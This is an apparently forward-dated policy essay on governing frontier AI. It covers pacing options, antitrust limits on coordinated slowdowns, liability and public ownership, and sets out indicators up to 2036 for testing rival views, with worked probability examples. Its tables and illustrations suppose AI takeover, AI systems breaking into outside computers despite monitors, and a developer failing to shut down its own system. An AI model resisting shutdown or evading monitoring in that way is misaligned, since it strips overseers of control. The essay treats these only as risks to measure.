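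This is a good answer only while the exemption lasts. Open models trail by months, so they would soon reach any fixed danger level. The government would then have to extend the rule to them or drop it, which would bring back the dilemma that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Open models would catch up with the companies even sooner if the rule had held the companies at that level in the meantime.

The project also doubts that wide access helps governments respond to a crisis. It suggests that sanctions on terrorist groups are easier to tighten with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The comparison works, but it undermines the project's first reply. If AI is easier to control when only a handful of firms have it, then a concentrated industry is safest, and that is what Narayanan and Kapoor said nonproliferation would produce.

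### Lawsuits and data centres

Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to take care in advance. Some evidence suggests that this works for harms to individuals. In October 2024 a mother sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families followed. Thirteen months after the first suit, the company stopped open-ended chats for users under 18. Regulators were also pressing the company, so the change can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. It was also slow for a product that teenagers use every day.

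Liability gives companies too weak an incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, which is an expected harm of $100 billion. A company worth $1.4 trillion would have an expected loss of only $14 billion, so it would have no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers could pay.

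In November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, seeking to prevent harm by blocking further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings about extinction. If they succeeded, a legal tool that consumer advocates normally use would achieve what misalignment researchers such as Krueger want.

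Limits on data centres are the most popular restriction with voters, as November's local ballot measures showed. They aim to protect residents from noise, water shortages and higher electricity bills. Seven companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, had signed a White House pledge to cover their data centres' energy needs without passing costs on to consumers, but the pledge isn't binding, according to BingX's *US Tech Giants Sign White House "Ratepayer Protection" Pledge*. Household electricity bills will show whether it works.

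These limits can be good for the neighbours, and some people who fear misaligned AI welcome them as a crude way of slowing AI down. But they may not have that effect, since companies can build elsewhere or move chips from advertising to AI research. Critics of concentrated power should also be wary, because a freeze on new building would make the chips that the largest companies already own more valuable and leave newcomers with nowhere to put their own.

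### Break-ups and public ownership

The usual remedy for concentrated power is antitrust law, which lets courts stop mergers, forbid exclusive contracts or break up companies. Its recent record in technology is mixed. In September 2025 a federal judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he banned exclusive contracts for its search engine and AI assistant and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. One of his reasons for restraint was that AI chatbots had given Google new competition.

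Public ownership would change who controls AI without adding competitors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models together rather than leaving them to Big Tech. An international agency would inspect national regulators, and countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) adds a security argument, citing the RAND Corporation's finding that without state help, companies may be unable to stop determined governments from stealing their models.

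A single public project would end the commercial race between American companies, which appeals to misalignment researchers. It would also put the most capable AI under one government, which Davidson and his co-authors describe as one route to a coup. Many critics of corporate power want democratic control of AI, but a project run by a security agency would offer little. The project is only a proposal, so the evidence comes from analogies, such as nuclear weapons programmes.

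### Four ways to slow down

In summer 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on pacing. In early August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* outlined four options for domestic rules.

| Option | What companies would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all their computing power to serve customers | They could prepare training data in advance for use afterwards |
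| Shares of computing power | Use, for example, at least 70% to serve customers and 25% for published safety research | It buys most of the extra time early, when AI is less dangerous and less useful for safety work |
| Older models only | Do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Limit on risk | Keep independent estimates of catastrophic risk below a ceiling | Assessors may be incompetent or give in to pressure, and governments may abuse the rule |

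The second option requires publication because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would pay the whole cost and have to share the results with its competitors. But companies wouldn't want to use their best secret methods in research they must publish, which could make the safety work less relevant.

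The project considers the fourth option the best if governments do it well. It gives an example in which AI goes from fully automated coding to beating top experts at nearly everything in 18 months. At full speed, the chance of an AI takeover in that time is 75%, and good regulation reduces it to about 40%. With three leading companies, this works out at roughly 1% a month for each:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 0.42

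The project admits that a 1% monthly risk is enormous, and compares it with the American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Under the same monthly ceiling, the total risk allowed rises to 66% if there are six companies instead of three, or if three companies take three years instead of 18 months. The ceiling therefore has to fall as more companies join or as development slows, or else pacing could add to the total risk.

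The third option could also serve as an experiment, and the two sides could learn more about their main disagreement from it than from most other rules. The project points out that people who doubt that AI will speed up its own research should not mind the rule, because on their view it would make little difference. If Anthropic had to use nine-month-old models and its progress hardly slowed, METR's guess that AI causes most of the acceleration would look wrong. If its pace fell most of the way back to the rate before October 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to take the feedback loop inside the laboratories more seriously.

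A month later, Amodei set out his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the attack on Hugging Face suggested to him that a similar swarm of agents might take over much of the internet within 6–12 months. The first step of his plan is to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do by itself. In the second step, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed. The third step extends this to authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

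By November, Amodei wanted legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on fully automated self-improvement and a slower pace overall. He still rejects a complete stop, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing American development would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer methods to steal. That depends on how much of their progress comes from copying, and accounts differ on this.

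### Why competitors may not agree to slow down

A company that slows down alone loses customers, so each has a reason to wait for the others. An agreement to slow down together could solve this, but American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that this law might prevent a coordinated pause.

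Good intentions are a weak defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The engineers said price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court answered that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that competitors could not override that decision on the grounds that competition was unsafe. An agreement between AI companies to delay their models would risk the same ruling.

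On 18 September 2026, days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, since executives can legally hold the same opinion. They will also have to show harm, which is difficult when both OpenAI and Anthropic released better models in November. Even a weak suit may lead lawyers to tell executives to stop discussing a slowdown.

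Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Both positions make sense if the two men mean different things by safety work. Companies can share test methods, warn each other about dangerous behaviour and lobby together for a law with little legal risk. Agreeing on limits to training or on release dates carries much more legal risk.

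Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The chamber is a business lobby, and its panel may not represent the whole profession. With guidance, companies would know what the government's own lawyers will do, but private customers could still sue for three times their losses. Andrew Ferguson, who became head of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, is a vice-chair of the White House task force, and Stan reports that he attended the meeting that set the accord's deadlines, but his involvement doesn't prevent others from suing.

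Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. A 1969 case gives their view some support. The US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed since 1953 not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies had presented their cooperation as a joint effort against smog, and they settled without admitting guilt. If the charge was true, they delayed pollution controls while claiming to work together for public health.

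Fifty years later, in 2019, the department used the same law to investigate four carmakers that had agreed with California on stricter emission limits than the federal government wanted. It dropped the case a few months later. AI companies that agree on a slowdown would face this risk too, because an administration that wants faster progress could treat their safety agreement as a cartel.

A legal limit avoids most of the problem with agreements between companies, because companies that obey the same law don't need one. The AI Futures Project's four options are all legal limits. OpenAI agrees in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that no single company should decide the pace of AI. The media scholar Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he objects to the industry policing itself. In *Okay, But Who Should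 Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a model for embedded evaluators, have influence because the government can punish the bank.

Even a law could protect leading AI companies from competition. Under the 70% rule, a start-up with a promising method but no customers could not train a leading model unless it rented out most of its chips. Established companies, meanwhile, could spend less on research and keep selling their existing products. Companies that lose billions of dollars a year would welcome that. The rule would need to exempt newcomers, at least until their models approach the abilities of the leaders' models.

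The companies' accounts would show whether pacing served safety or profit. If research spending fell, prices rose and safety teams stayed the same size, Hanley and Rao's suspicion would look right. If much of the money and computing power moved to safety work, and independent evaluators found fewer dangerous behaviours in each new model, Amodei's explanation would look more plausible. A law on pacing should therefore require companies to report these figures from the start.

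### Whether competition makes developers careless

The case for pacing assumes that competition weakens safety, and evidence from inside the industry supports this. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training models whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that such one-sided promises made little sense while competitors raced ahead. OpenAI also reportedly put its release schedule ahead of staff warnings, which suggests the same pressure.

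Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, which he calls a race to the top. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in those practices. The published record partly fits this. Anthropic announced a policy linking safeguards to its models' abilities in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced similar policies in December 2023 and May 2024. But the British government had asked companies for such policies before its November 2023 summit, so imitation may only partly explain the later ones.

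Investor pressure also works in both directions. Basu reports that Altman would delay OpenAI's share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions", though it was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

The number of leading AI developers has hardly changed since 2023, so nobody can compare how safely they act under more and less competition. Hospitals provide a better test. In the 1990s English hospitals competed for contracts from health authorities, which could see prices and waiting times but not death rates. In *Competition and Quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) found that where competition was stronger, waiting times fell but more heart attack patients died. From 2006 the government fixed prices and let patients choose their hospital, with more information about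 quality. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) found that competition saved lives after these changes.

AI developers are closer to the hospitals of the 1990s, because customers can see how fast and capable a model is but not whether its developer seals its test environments or checks its training tasks. If the comparison holds, more competition would make developers faster and more careless for now, as misalignment researchers fear. Once honest auditors publish results that customers understand, competition could make developers safer, which would suit the critics who want more rivals. In that case, independent audits should come before break-ups.

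Even perfectly informed customers can't solve the whole problem. A hospital's patients are harmed by its mistakes, but a company that buys an AI agent may not care much whether the agent breaks into someone else's computers. Reducing harm to outsiders through competition requires penalties as well as published results, and the White House accord provides neither.

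## What evidence up to 2036 should change each side's mind

Narayanan has been unusually specific about what would change his mind. The AI Futures Project has mostly shown how it responds to evidence by changing its forecast dates. No critic of concentrated AI power is well known for an equally clear statement, which makes that position the hardest to test. The next ten years could still change a reasonable reader's views substantially, but only if people agree beforehand on what would count as evidence.

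### What people say would change their minds

The fullest list comes from a conversation in April 2025, Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Narayanan agreed that several observations would count against his view that the need for real-world feedback limits AI's progress:

- Training on games and simulations makes AI good at open-ended real tasks.
- A small team builds an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it is far too slow and expensive to sell. He called this "super convincing", because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.
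- By 2026, a general-purpose assistant can send emails and book flights well enough that people want to use it.
- AI companies let their own systems lead teams, handle procurement and move large sums of money.

He also said what could change his mind about policy. If each advance in AI helped attackers more than defenders, that would suggest a level of ability at which to consider slowing down. If a trial showed that AI could talk high-school students through making smallpox, he could see a case for some kind of pause, unless freely available models were just as capable.

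His more recent statements suggest that he would need stronger evidence to change his mind. In the conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal technology view "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. But he added that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In September, after Anthropic published a graph of how much of its research it had automated, Narayanan predicted that automating even 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs would not cause such a break, because people would still do the essential but hard-to-specify work between the tasks. He pointed to software teams that still need engineers even though AI writes nearly all their code.

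The two positions are compatible because giving AI a task is different from giving it authority over budgets and staff. Still, someone who expected high automation to change his mind would be disappointed. It would help to set a threshold before the next data are published. One possible threshold is AI approving most of a company's large experiments without human sign-off.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly. This suggests that one clear failure should lower confidence in their other predictions. But they also say their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, and that a person can accept one without the other. If AI spread through the economy in five years, their account of adoption would be wrong, but their claim that people can control AI without first aligning it might still hold.

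The AI Futures Project has already changed its forecasts in response to slower progress. When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. By that November, when Asterisk published their joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor, all three had moved their dates later by two to four years. The project says it will keep revising its forecasts as evidence comes in.

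Forecasters are right to choose later dates when progress is slow, but they could postpone the intelligence explosion every year and remain just as sure that it will come and that misaligned systems will then take over. They should become less confident in the explosion itself if AI does most of the research and progress still doesn't speed up. Evidence about whether misaligned systems would take over has to come from how the systems behave.

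Critics of concentrated AI power may have said in little-noticed interviews or talks what would change their minds. Their argument also makes such conditions harder to state, since the AI Now Institute expects harm whether or not AI works. A fair condition might be that, by 2032, people can refuse or successfully appeal automated decisions at work and by public agencies, and companies outside today's leading group have taken much of the market. If both happened, the institute's central claim would be hard to maintain, however capable AI had become.

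Critics' doubts about the technology are easier to turn into tests. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that companies train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, so fast gains on such problems don't show that AI can direct research. He cites an experiment from that summer in which AI agents worked on the research questions of new, unpublished conference submissions, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

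The implied condition is that agents learn to abandon a bad idea and find a better one. Researchers could repeat the experiment every year with new papers. Narayanan, whose group has tested agents on open-ended research, thinks AI may soon overcome such limits. If agents met the condition, that would answer Salvaggio's doubts about self-improvement, but it would not show a critic of concentrated power who benefits.

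### Forecasts that already have deadlines

On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra registered predictions for 31 December 2026. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. She gave a 5% chance that AI would beat the top expert in every field. She thought AI could probably organise a child's birthday party by then, but not a wedding with 100 guests. She also thought it probably couldn't write a publishable paper for a leading mathematics or computer science journal from scratch. By October, AI had produced results well beyond that.

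Predictions like these make forecasters accountable, but a good score over one year is weak evidence of who is right in the long run. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced the second round of a yearly survey and reported on the first, which had 413 forecasters. Those who expected AI to surpass people at every cognitive task by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. Epoch AI describes the survey as tracking "something akin to an 'AI 2027 worldview'", but its benchmark questions didn't separate people who hold that view from people who don't.

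Longer forecasts do separate them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey that asked its expert panel when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To qualify, a commercial system must outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance by 2039.

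Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would pass a harder test, beating top experts at virtually all tasks, before 2028, which is 13 months away. Assuming a typical panel member would put that chance at 2%, a reader's odds on the forecasters' view over the panel's should fall by between a third and two-thirds if no such system arrives by then. If one does arrive, those odds should rise by a factor of between 17 and 33.

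Slow adoption of AI outside the AI companies would be much weaker evidence against the forecasters, since their scenario depends mainly on AI use inside those companies. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025), the software developer Steve Newman described a fast and a slow path to AGI and treated the speed-up of AI research as the most important sign.

In Newman's slow scenario, AI about doubles the speed of people looking for breakthroughs, and the world of 2035 is still recognisable. If METR is right about Anthropic, researchers there have already sped up by more than that, so the scenario is too slow by the measure he cared about most.

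### Observations to watch for

Most existing questions are about how capable AI will become, and few good ones address the source of harm. Some thresholds in the table come from published forecasts or definitions, and the rest are suggestions. The two columns of expectations show what each side's published views imply. The main opponents of researchers who fear misaligned AI are Narayanan and Kapoor on timelines, and critics of concentrated power on harm and regulation.

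| Subject and deadline (end of year) | Observation | Who could settle it | What researchers who fear misaligned AI would expect | What their opponents would expect | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines, 2028 | A leading developer could lose all its technical staff and keep at least 75% of its pace | An outside evaluator with access to the company | Likely, unless someone deliberately slows development | Very unlikely | Nobody will dismiss the staff to find out, so evaluators have to estimate |
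| Timelines, 2030 | An AI assistant books the right flight on ordinary websites in 99 of 100 attempts | Researchers who test agents on real websites | Plausible by then, probable by 2035 | Unlikely | Airlines may redesign their websites for AI |
| Timelines, 2030 | AI beats the best human teams at forecasting world events two years in a row, with at least 10% less error | Metaculus contests open to both | Likely | No | The human teams may use the same AI |
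| Timelines, 2033 | American output per hour grows by at least 5% in each of two consecutive years | The Bureau of Labor Statistics | Likely, if AI can do nearly all work by then | Unlikely | A rebound from a recession |
| Timelines, 2035 | Most of an expert panel agrees that AGI exists, by the panel's 2026 definition | The Forecasting Research Institute or a successor | Likely | No | The panel's membership may change |
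| Harm, 2029 | An AI system breaks into outside computers although its developer had sealed its tests, run its monitors and checked its training tasks | Legally required incident reports, followed by an independent inquiry | Likely, with growing damage | Rare | People may redefine "ordinary precautions" after each incident |
| Harm, 2030 | In a yearly contest, each new generation of AI helps automated attackers more than defenders, three times in a row | A government agency that runs the contest | Plausible | Unlikely, if defenders keep building up their defences | The rules may favour one side |
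| Harm, 2031 | A developer tries for a week to shut down its own system and fails | Government AI security institutes | Possible | Very unlikely | Criminals may be running the copies |
| Harm, 2032 | A leader uses AI to carry out an order that staff had refused | A court or public inquiry | Possible, but not their main fear | Likely | Secrecy |
| Regulation, 2028 | An auditor's finding delays a leading model by at least 90 days | Auditors' reports and company filings | Unlikely without a law behind the auditor | Unlikely while companies choose their auditors | A company may blame the auditor for a delay it wanted anyway |
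| Regulation, 2032 | Three years after audits or licences become compulsory, no new company has trained a model large enough to need one | The regulator's register | No clear prediction | Likely, because of regulatory capture | The price of chips may keep newcomers out |

Researchers already have ways to run some of these tests. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), by Kapoor, Narayanan and others, describes CRUX, in which researchers give agents long, messy, real tasks and study a few attempts closely. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked 69 leading economists and several hundred other people what economic effects they expected from AI, and their answers can be used in the productivity test. For the contest between attackers and defenders, Narayanan wants something like the Cyber Grand Challenge, run until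 2016 by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which automated systems had to secure software against one another.

In most of these tests, a positive result should change a reader's mind much more than a negative one. Suppose the chance of a failed week-long shutdown by 2031 is 20% if the researchers who fear misaligned AI are right and 1% if they are wrong. A reader who starts at even odds should become 95% confident that they are right if such a failure occurs (a likelihood ratio of 20), but should drop only to 45% if none does (a ratio of about 0.81).

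The AGI test is the exception. If the chance of AGI by 2035 is 85% on the AI Futures Project's view and 5% on Narayanan and Kapoor's, its failure to arrive by then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.16. A reader who started at even odds should then be 14% confident in the project's view. No other result in the table could lower confidence in that view as much, but the answer won't come for nine years.

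The audit test would not favour either side, since both expect it to fail under the present arrangement. It is still worth watching because both want audits, and they would be equally surprised if an auditor hired by the company caused a long delay.

### Illustration: one finding counted twice

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that AI research is now compounding and that Anthropic has had a one-off gain. She reads METR's estimate that the company's pace has doubled, and judges this four times as likely if research is compounding. Five days later she learns that the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. She treats this as a second finding and gives it the same four-to-one ratio. Multiplying the ratios gives odds of 16 to 1, so she is now 94% confident that research is compounding.

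But Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single reason for their new forecast, so their announcement adds evidence only where it goes beyond the report. Once METR had published, the chance of such an announcement might have been 95% if research is compounding and 90% if it isn't, since the forecasters would have reacted to the report either way. The ratio is about 1.06, so the correct odds are about 4.2 to 1, or 81% confidence that research is compounding.

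A critic of concentrated power could make the same mistake by counting the data-centre boom twice. The boom can both raise the largest companies' share of AI chips and lower the measured labour share, so these changes may not be two separate signs that AI enriches its owners.

### Illustration: ten safe years

Suppose Ana gives a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by the end of 2036, Ben gives 0.1%, and Carla finds them equally credible. If the ten years pass safely, Ana will have given that outcome a 90% chance and Ben 99.9%. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.999, or about 0.90, so Carla's confidence in Ana falls from 50% to about 47%.

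Ben's estimate was a hundredth of Ana's, yet one safe decade has raised Carla's confidence in him by only three percentage points. If Ana kept giving 10% for each later decade, Carla's confidence in her would take about 210 safe years to fall to 10%.

A single uneventful year is even weaker evidence against the fear of misaligned AI. Cotra complained that some people assume anyone who fears AI must be predicting imminent doom, and so treat each uneventful year as a refutation. She put the probability of an unrecoverable loss of control by the end of 2026 at 0.5%, and thought that "nothing too crazy" would most likely happen.

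Carla would learn much more from intermediate signs. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on three signs that would probably come before a catastrophe, such as a failed shutdown. Ana gives each a 40% chance of appearing by 2036, Ben gives each 10%, and the three have separate causes. If none appears, the likelihood ratio is (0.6 / 0.9)³, or about 0.30, and Carla's confidence in Ana's view falls from 50% to 23%. If exactly one appears, her confidence rises to 64%.

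Ana shouldn't then lower her estimate by the full amount a second time because no catastrophe has happened. She would have expected the signs to come first, so she already counted most of that evidence when she adjusted for their absence. If the three signs turn out to share a cause, their absence is also weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

### When the terms change

The Forecasting Research Institute's post about its panel defines AGI in two ways. The main text compares AI with a professional who is better than 90% of colleagues, while a footnote requires AI to outperform the best human on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. AI could meet the first definition years before the second, so both sides could claim they had won.

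Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that even after someone builds AGI, people may not know it. In the joint essay they describe strong AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings. This may well be right, but it weakens their promise that strong AGI by 2035 would refute them, because a defender of their view could always say the surroundings weren't ready.

The human side of a comparison can also change as AI improves. Cotra discussed a proposal to track the share of real programming problems on GitHub that AI solves. Once AI can solve one kind of problem, programmers give it every problem of that kind and are left with the ones it can't solve. AI's share could then stop rising while its ability kept growing. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting test has a similar weakness, because better AI also helps people forecast better. The institute's main definition avoids this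 problem by comparing AI with how well people performed in 2025.

Companies' predictions also need clearly defined terms before they can be tested. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* first had to establish what Anthropic meant by "powerful AI", which the company had explained in several places. According to the post, the prediction was unlikely to come true. The deadline is now a few months away.

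Forecasting questions about laws can have the same problem. One question in a Metaculus contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten was whether the United States would enact an AI safety statute or executive order in 2026. Whether the June order for a voluntary framework counts depends on the question's exact wording, and a "yes" would be little evidence that companies had to change what they did.

One remedy is to let a panel vote on what has happened, but panellists are then forecasting one another's opinions. *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, needed a correction over a question of this kind. The panel is due to run for only three years, so someone would have to reconvene it to vote on whether AGI had arrived in 2035.

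Narayanan would rather compare whole worldviews against many indicators and let people judge which fits better. This makes it harder for either side to dismiss an unfavorable result by disputing the wording of a single question, but it gives the judges a lot of freedom. The two sides could limit that freedom by choosing the judges together and writing down the indicators now.

### When a warning works

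Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong on 1 January, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger had been exaggerated. The best evidence came from places that had done less, such as Italy, which prepared late and also had few serious failures. This suggests at least some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary.

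AI forecasts have the same problem. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", but they also urge companies to slow down in the same post. If companies do so and the milestone doesn't arrive, the forecasters and their critics can still disagree about whether the warning worked or was never needed.

Forecasters can make a missed milestone easier to interpret by giving two probabilities, one with a slowdown and one without. Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down and 20% if companies do, while a sceptic gives it 5% either way. If nobody slows down and the milestone doesn't arrive, the forecaster had given that outcome a 40% chance and the sceptic 95%, a ratio of 0.42. A reader who started with equal confidence in both should then drop to 30% confidence in the forecaster.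 If it doesn't arrive after a slowdown, the ratio is 0.84 (80% to 95%), and she should drop only to 46%.

"Substantial" also needs a number, or people will later count every disappointment as a slowdown. One option is to count only a law or agreement that cuts the leading company's computing power for research by at least a quarter for six months, which would exclude a model arriving a month late.

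The other groups can make the same excuse. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", so if AI spreads slowly because governments followed their advice, that is weaker evidence that it would have spread slowly anyway. If courts break up the largest AI companies in 2030 and power disperses, critics of concentrated power will reasonably say that this happened because people listened to them.

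Comparisons between companies or countries can help, as they did with Italy. If American developers slow down and a Chinese developer with similar chips doesn't, the Chinese developer's results would show roughly what the slowdown prevented. Such comparisons work badly for extinction, because one reckless developer could harm everyone. They work better for intermediate signs such as break-ins, which researchers can count separately at companies that slowed down and companies that didn't.

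### When companies hold the evidence

Some of the evidence most likely to change Narayanan's mind is inside AI companies. He told Cotra that AI having broad authority within these companies would be "really strong evidence". She had already conceded that outsiders probably wouldn't see it. Newman likewise doubted that anyone outside the leading companies could tell how much AI was speeding up research.

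METR's work at Anthropic was a partial answer. Anthropic redacted some material, but METR kept the right to disclose that and to state whether its findings depended on what was missing. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, which most company reports don't tell them. Publishing the redacted evidence would not have ended the argument, because METR thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

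A company's choice of what to publish, and when, can mislead readers even if every figure is correct. Salvaggio notes that METR's report came out shortly before Anthropic's share sale. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of getting an impressive graph of its research speed in a given quarter if its research is compounding, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the company publishes every quarter, an impressive graph in any one quarter is 2.5 times as likely if its research is compounding than if it isn't. If the company instead waits for a good quarter and publishes only that one, it has a 94% chance of having an impressive graph to show within a year if its research is compounding and a 59% chance if it isn't, so the graph is only about 1.6 times as likely. Publishing the same measures on a fixed timetable would remove that problem.

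Critics of concentrated power also need evidence that organizations keep secret. Employers know how often their software rejects applicants, and public agencies know how many people they have wrongly accused, but neither has much reason to publish the figures. A rule requiring them to report how many automated decisions people appealed, and how many appeals succeeded, would give these critics evidence, as METR's access did for people who worry about self-improvement.

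Redactions could also expire, since old methods are less useful to competitors. If Anthropic agreed to release the withheld evidence after two years, readers in late 2028 could check whether AI caused most of the acceleration in 2026. METR could leave a sealed copy of its own predictions with a third party now, so that nobody could revise them, and publish them when the evidence is released.
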